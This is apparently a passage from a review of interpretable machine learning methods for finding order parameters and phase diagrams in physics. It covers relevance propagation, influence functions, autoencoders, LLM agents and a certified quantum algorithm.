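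*Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* (Blücher, Kades and colleagues, 2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a convolutional network that inferred a coupling from configurations of a three-dimensional field theory. Three filters matched the magnetization, its negative and the staggered magnetization, and each was highly relevant in the expected phase. A fourth was most relevant in the disordered phase. From its weights, the researchers constructed a new observable that measures local differences in the field. When they added it to the standard observables, a simpler network became about as accurate as the convolutional one in that phase. This is better evidence than the relevance scores alone that the new observable carries information the standard ones lack, although the convolutional network may not compute exactly the same quantity.

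An influence function estimates how much one training configuration affects the prediction for one test configuration. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Detection with Neural Networks*, used influence functions on a network that classified phases of a one-dimensional chain of interacting fermions, and concluded that it had learned the correct order parameter. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) reports that, in one of the ordered phases, the most helpful training configurations balanced closeness to the transition against having an order parameter similar to that of the test configuration. One has to know the order parameter to recognize such a pattern, so the method is better for checking a proposed quantity than for finding one.

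### Equally accurate models

The main difficulty for all these methods is that models with the same accuracy can use different quantities. For the Ising model with equal numbers of up and down spins, Ponte and Melko varied the penalty on large coefficients. Accuracy stayed at about 90% over a wide range of penalties, while the decision function changed continuously. The function matched the known order parameter only near the strongest penalty that still allowed high accuracy. The other decision functions worked equally well on new data, so Ponte and Melko argue that these functions did not result from overfitting.

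Cybiński and colleagues found the same with TetrisCNN. Many combinations of branches gave almost identical accuracy, and a stronger penalty removed the larger patches with little effect on performance. They describe the selected formula as a simple representative of many possible formulas, and note that noisy experimental data tend to allow more of these.

The question still has an answer for a particular trained network, because that network computes a definite function, even if another network with the same accuracy computes a different one. But a formula from one network is little evidence of what another computes unless the result is stable. The formula for the 42-atom experiment was stable across random starting weights and different pairings of the snapshots.

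A related objection is that a readable architecture can predetermine the answer. A single-site branch can only compute m, a degree-four kernel on a small gauge lattice can only use plaquettes, and a heavy penalty on pairs favours the magnetization over the energy. Researchers can test this by loosening the restrictions and checking whether the answer changes. When Cybiński and colleagues gave TetrisCNN patches of up to 8 by 8, patches larger than 2 by 2 were irrelevant to both experiments. This supports the formula as a description of the data, but one would still need inputs on which the formula and its alternatives give different results to test whether an ordinary network uses it too.

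Most of the tests also recover physics that was already known. Methods need to be checked against known answers, but knowing the answer makes the task easier. Wetzel and colleagues point out that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept from a list, and much harder to discover a concept without such a list. Researchers who know the answer can also choose the right kernel, patch or set of inputs in advance.

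### Has any method found an unknown order parameter?

The clearest example comes from a kernel machine rather than a neural network. *Revealing the Phase Diagram of Kitaev Materials by Machine Learning* (2020) applied the tensor kernel to a model of magnets on a honeycomb lattice, where the direction of each bond determines which spin components interact. The machine produced a phase diagram and explicit order parameters, including those of two magnetic phases with an unusual repeating pattern. *Machine-Learned Phase Diagrams of Generalized Kitaev Honeycomb Magnets* (2021) describes both phases as novel.

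In 2026, a neural network helped find a new formula for a more limited kind of order. de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained an autoencoder on unlabelled snapshots of a square array of atoms. One of its two active compressed variables revealed an unexpected cluster inside a region where earlier work had found order along the edges. In this cluster, the order appeared mainly at the four corners. A search for a formula to separate it from edge order gave

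f = x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃,

where each product contains two diagonally opposite corners.

Much of this result came from the researchers, who inspected the autoencoder's predictions, noticed the corners and restricted the search to products of two corner atoms. The formula was also positive in two other phases, so they subtracted a term for order in the rest of the array. A quarter turn of a square array exchanges the two diagonals, so in an ideal array there is no reason for one product to have twice the weight of the other. The order involves four atoms however large the array is, so it is an effect of the boundary, not a new phase of the bulk material.

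de Schoulepnikoff and colleagues found a second unexpected region in simulated data for a quantum spin chain. The formula gave positive weight to agreement between nearest neighbours and negative weight to agreement at longer distances. In chains of 15, 45 and 75 spins, the region shrank and the signal weakened as the chain grew, which suggests that it too may be a finite-size effect.

*Fully Automated Discovery of Phase Diagrams Using Agentic Large Language Models* (Amelung, Nägele and Marquardt, 2026) introduced a system in which two agents based on large language models carry out the whole analysis. One examines simulated measurements, writes code for candidate order parameters and proposes a rule that assigns phases. The other chooses further measurements and fits the boundaries. Since the rule is explicit code, there is no hidden classifier to interpret.

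Amelung and colleagues ran the agents on a magnet that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had studied in that form. After using 241 of the 1,000 simulated experiments they were allowed, the agents returned a phase diagram with a magnetized phase, a spiral phase and a crystal of whirl-like patterns called skyrmions. The researchers' own calculations supported the result. The phase diagram was new, but all three phases were of known types, and the agents' instructions included examples of common phases and order parameters.

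The same system also shows how a measurable difference can be mistaken for a phase transition. In one benchmark, all five runs reported a central phase that does not exist. The agents usually described it as polarized along y and the regions around it as polarized along x. The spin direction changes with the applied field, but no transition separates these regions.

Other recent methods find phases without producing an order parameter. *Autonomous phase discovery* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder to compress the ground states of a quantum model, then adjusted the model's couplings to move away from the states already seen. On a spin chain with up to 200 phases, the method found up to 25 more phases than random sampling with the same number of ground-state calculations. It guides the search with a distance between compressed states, which is not a physical formula.

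In *Certified Discovery of Quantum Phase Diagrams*, Liu, Preskill and Huang (2026) give a quantum algorithm that needs no order parameter, symmetry or training data. It carries a known ground state through the space of couplings and applies a weak, low-frequency disturbance. A response proves that the energy gap above the ground state has become small, which marks a possible phase boundary. They prove that continuous transitions always produce such a response, provided the gap shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the system's size. The algorithm needs at least one correctly prepared ground state in each gapped region. Others can reproduce the measured response that serves as its certificate, but this response doesn't identify the kind of order on either side of the boundary.
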